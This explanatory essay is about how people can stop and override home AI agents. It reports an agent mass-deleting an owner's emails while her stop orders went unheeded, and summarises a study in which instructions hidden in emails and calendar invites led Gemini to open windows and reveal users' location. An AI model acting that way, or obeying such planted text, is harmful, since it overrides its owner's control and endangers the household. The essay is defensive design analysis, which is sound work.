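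### Why three orders to stop had no effect

According to OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), OpenClaw's default in January 2026 was to hold new messages until the current task ended, then pass them to the model together. If Yue was using that default, the model hadn't received her orders, so it wasn't disregarding them. Her version and settings aren't public, so this is an inference.

OpenClaw also had a stop command that bypassed the model. Tom's Hardware reports that other users told Yue a plain "stop" was hard-coded, so ordinary software would recognise it and end the task. But the software recognised a message only if the whole message matched a phrase on its list. Within two days of her posts, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list and accepted exclamation marks after a phrase. The release notes don't mention Yue, but the choice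 of phrases makes a coincidence unlikely. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of the orders she typed.

The single word "stop" would probably have worked, but three orders that were more explicit failed. An owner watching her email disappear is likely to add words, and with this design each added word made the command less likely to work.

By July OpenClaw had also changed how it handles ordinary messages. A new message now reaches the model during a task, but only after the commands already running have finished, according to OpenClaw's *Command queue*. This helps if the agent deletes emails in batches of 20 and checks its messages between batches, but it wouldn't help much if a single command looped through the whole inbox, because the owner's message would wait for the loop to end. She would need the real stop command or a setting that makes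 every new message interrupt the task.

She could also misread the agent's response. When OpenClaw reports that it has queued a follow-up message, the message is still waiting and has not yet affected the task. Someone in a hurry could easily think "queued" meant that her order had taken effect.

### Six kinds of override

"Stop" can mean several things, and the right one depends on what has gone wrong.

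| Override | What it does | What it doesn't affect | Who should be able to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mute | Turns off the microphones | Tasks already running | Anyone in the room |
| Pause | Prevents the agent from taking another step | Steps it has finished | Anyone in the home |
| Cancel | Ends a task for good | Steps it has finished, and other tasks | Whoever set the task, and the owner |
| Undo | Reverses finished steps where possible | Messages that people have already read | Whoever's data or money is involved |
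| Disconnect | Withdraws the agent's access to an account or the internet | Work that needs neither | The account holder |
| Power off | Stops everything on the device | Tasks on a company's servers | Anyone who can reach the plug |

Muting would not have helped Yue, and on a smart speaker it can make things worse. An owner who mutes the microphones because the assistant is behaving strangely can no longer tell it to stop by voice.

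She might have avoided the run by disconnecting the agent from her email account. The commands in the screenshot used Gmail, and Google lets people withdraw a program's access to their account from a phone. Few people would think of that in three minutes while looking at a chat window, so makers of these agents should put a disconnect option in the same place as the chat.

Yue ended the task by killing the program on the Mac mini where it was running. Owners of an agent that runs on a company's servers, such as Meta's Muse, cannot do this and depend entirely on the stop command the company gives them.

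Even a perfect stop leaves some damage. If an agent trashes *r* emails a minute, the number it gets through is

*r* × (minutes until the owner notices + minutes until the stop takes effect).

If an agent deletes 100 emails a minute, an owner who notices after one minute and needs four more to stop it loses 500. If she could stop it the moment she noticed, she would still lose 100. An agent that works unattended therefore needs a way to undo its actions as well as a fast way to stop it. It should also choose reversible actions when it can, such as moving emails to the trash instead of deleting them permanently.

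### A stop that the model can't overrule

Safety rules for factory machinery settled much of this long ago. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires the stop function to be available at all times and to override every other function in every mode of operation. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it deliberately. European machinery law adds that an emergency stop must back up other safety measures, not replace them.

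OpenClaw falls short of this standard in two ways. To stop a background process the agent started, owners are told to ask the agent to end it, so the stop depends on the software they are trying to stop. And since September 2026, some interrupted tasks resume after a restart, according to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026). This is convenient after a power cut, but an owner who restarts her computer to end a task may find the agent continuing it, which the factory rule forbids.

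An emergency stop for a home agent could be a small program that runs separately from the model and has a button on the device and in the app. When someone presses it, the program would

1. refuse any further action the model requests,
2. end every command already running, including background ones,
3. clear the waiting messages and scheduled tasks, and
4. keep everything stopped until a person starts it again.

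The third step matters because a stopped agent may otherwise pick up the next job in the queue. For this reason, OpenClaw now cancels the waiting jobs before the active one. According to All Things How, many owners also confuse the chat command that ends a task with the command that shuts down OpenClaw's main program. One button that did both would be easier to use in a hurry.

An abrupt stop can itself cause harm. If an agent is moving photos to a new disk and has deleted some before copying them, stopping it halfway could lose them. Industrial machines have a similar problem, so on some of them the emergency stop brings moving parts safely to rest before it cuts the power. A home agent should be allowed to finish a step that takes a second, but not a loop that takes ten minutes. It should also copy before it deletes, so that stopping it is safe at any point in the task.

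Having the model interpret stop requests has one advantage, because people don't speak in fixed phrases. The owner might say "no, not those!" or "what are you doing?", and a model could recognise that both are probably objections. A list of stop phrases can't cover everything, and OpenClaw's list matches only whole messages, which is sensible because "stop at the bakery" shouldn't end a task.

How sure should it be before it stops? Let *p* be the probability that she wants it to stop, *C* the cost of stopping by mistake and *L* the cost of carrying on when she wanted it to stop. Stopping is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

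*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If resuming a task takes Yue one minute and restoring her email takes 99, the agent should stop whenever the probability that she wants it to is above 1%. Her 6:00 message, "What's going on?", easily meets that standard. For an ambiguous message like this one, pausing is better than cancelling because the agent keeps its place. The maker can therefore use both methods, as long as the model can only add stops and can never override the owner when she presses the stop button.

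### Whether people use the controls they have

Most smart speakers have had a mute button from the start, but owners have mostly ignored it. In *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) had 17 owners keep a diary, then interviewed them and 17 non-owners. The owners rarely used the privacy controls, which the researchers thought met people's needs poorly.

The mute button illustrates the mismatch. It turns off the one thing the speaker is for, and the owner has to walk over to turn it back on. She would also have to anticipate an argument to keep it private.

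Later studies found similar problems with other controls. Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers for *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019). Almost half didn't know that the companies kept their recordings permanently, only a quarter had ever reviewed any, and very few had deleted one. For *PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2021), Chandrasekaran, Banerjee and colleagues gave 24 households prototypes of two alternatives to the button, one that blocked the speaker's microphones and one that cut its power. People cared about how easy the devices were to use and how they looked in the room, so an override that works well can still go unused if people dislike its appearance.

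These studies are small and concern speakers that mostly answered questions, so they don't show that agents can do without a stop button. Factory workers also rarely press the emergency stop, but factories still need one. A privacy control gives people little privacy if they seldom use it, but an emergency control is needed even if it has to work only perhaps once in several years.

But if people almost never use a control, they may not know how it works when they need it. Yue works in AI safety and still had to guess the phrase. A maker could have each new owner start a harmless task during setup, such as counting aloud to 100, and then stop it. This would take half a minute, and the owner would learn which command works and how quickly.

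### Who may stop the agent in a shared home

Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, studied 18 people in shared smart homes and found that whoever installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, running and fixing them. Most participants were installers, so the study probably understates how frustrating this is for everyone else.

OpenClaw takes this further because its developers built it as a personal assistant for one person. When an unknown number messages it, OpenClaw by default requires the owner to approve the sender first. In a shared session, it also checks whether the person asking to cancel a task is allowed to. Both rules protect the owner from strangers. But if the owner's agent started deleting the family's shared photos while she was on a plane, her son's text saying "stop" might do nothing. He would have to find the Mac mini and unplug it, and in the kitchen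 with two identical Mac minis, he would also have to know which one was hers.

Stopping a task can require less authority than starting one. Letting the neighbour tell the agent to unlock the front door would put the household at risk, while letting her pause it would usually only cause a delay. A physical pause button should therefore work for anyone in the home, without an account or a recognised voice. Pausing the agent remotely should need the owner's approval, because otherwise any stranger with the owner's number could disable it.

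People could misuse the pause button. A child could pause the agent just before it turns off his games console, and a burglar could pause it before it reports a broken window. The maker can address the child's misuse by notifying the owner of who was home when the agent stopped, and by letting only her resume the task. Smoke alarms, calls for help and burglar alarms should run separately from the agent, so that pausing it doesn't affect them.

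A fixed hierarchy, in which only the owner can cancel a task or disconnect the agent, is riskier. A controlling husband who set up the agent could have it track his wife's movements, and she could only pause it. So she should also be able to permanently withdraw her own phone, calendar and voice from the agent, even if he objects.

### When a stranger gives the orders

The owner may also need to stop an agent that is following somebody else's instructions. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested prompt injection on Google's Gemini assistants, using their own accounts. They hid instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, and the assistant followed those instructions when the user later asked an ordinary question about emails or meetings.

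The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks. Some had only digital effects, such as deleting calendar events or sending spam. Others made the assistant open the windows in a flat, turn on the boiler, reveal the user's location or stream video of them. An open window puts everyone in the home at risk, including people who have never used the assistant.

They rated each threat by combining its impact with its likelihood, and put 73% of the threats between high and critical. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, covering the equipment, expertise, knowledge and time an attacker needs, how often the attack is possible, and how much the victim has to do. Take an attack that a beginner with a laptop could prepare in a day and carry out at any time, knowing only the victim's email address, and that starts when she asks about her meetings. It scores

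(3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 ≈ 2.7,

which counts as very likely. The scale treats opening a window as a severe impact, because a burglar could climb in, and a severe impact that is very likely gives a "very high" risk.

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google responded with more confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers to detect hidden instructions. The researchers estimated that such measures could lower the risks to between very low and medium. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the attacks had worked on its live products, but it says it made the fixes a high priority.

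The confirmations probably couldn't have achieved this reduction alone. Even if they made the attack depend so heavily on the victim that the last score fell from 2 to 0, the average would still be 2.3 and the risk from an open window would still be high. A severe threat drops to medium on this scale only if the average falls below 1.2. The other defences would therefore have to account for most of the reduction, for instance by making attacks much harder to write. Google says it tested these defences extensively, but it did so internally, and the statement in the study gives no success rate.

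### Whether confirmation prompts work

A confirmation prompt lets the owner override the agent before it acts, but only if she pays attention. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that just 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions shown when they installed an app. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked responses to repeated warnings, using brain scans and eye tracking over five days and a three-week experiment on participants' own phones. Attention declined over the five days, though it partly recovered overnight, and in the phone experiment people heeded the warnings less and less. Warnings that changed their appearance remained considerably more effective.

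However, people don't ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates. The design and frequency of a warning seem to matter a great deal, so a maker can't blame careless users for every prompt they click through.

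Suppose an assistant asks for confirmation 40 times a day, and six requests a year are harmful. If the owner properly considers only 30% of the requests, she approves about four of the six harmful ones. If the assistant instead asks twice a day, only about locks, payments, mass deletions and messages to strangers, she might consider 90% of them. She would then approve less than one harmful request a year, provided all six fall into those categories. Asking less often would protect her better. The assistant could handle lights and timers without asking, because she can easily reverse those actions.

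The approval prompt also has to describe the action accurately. If the model writes the prompt, hidden text in an email could make it word the prompt as "Shall I air the kitchen?" before it opens a ground-floor window at midnight. So ordinary code should write the prompt from the command. The same OpenClaw release that added Yue's stop phrases fixed flaws that could have let a hidden command run under misleading approval text.

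A device without a screen makes all of this harder. On a phone, Yue could have scrolled through the list of emails before approving their deletion. A speaker would need more than 21 minutes to read out 400 subject lines of eight words each at 150 words a minute. Asking "Shall I delete 400 emails?" takes two seconds, but the owner can't tell whether they include the message from her doctor. The speaker could send the list to her phone and wait for her approval, or move the emails to the trash and tell her she has 30 days to restore them.

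Anyone within earshot can also answer a spoken question, including the neighbour or a character on television. A code word would prevent the television from answering, but the neighbour would learn it the first time the owner said it aloud. For a lock or a large payment, the smart speaker should send the request to the owner's phone and require her to unlock the phone to approve it.

Often nobody is there to answer. One solution is a countdown, in which the assistant announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless someone objects within ten seconds. This is reasonable for switching off the lights in an empty living room but wrong for opening a window, because a burglar would benefit most when the house is empty and nobody can object.
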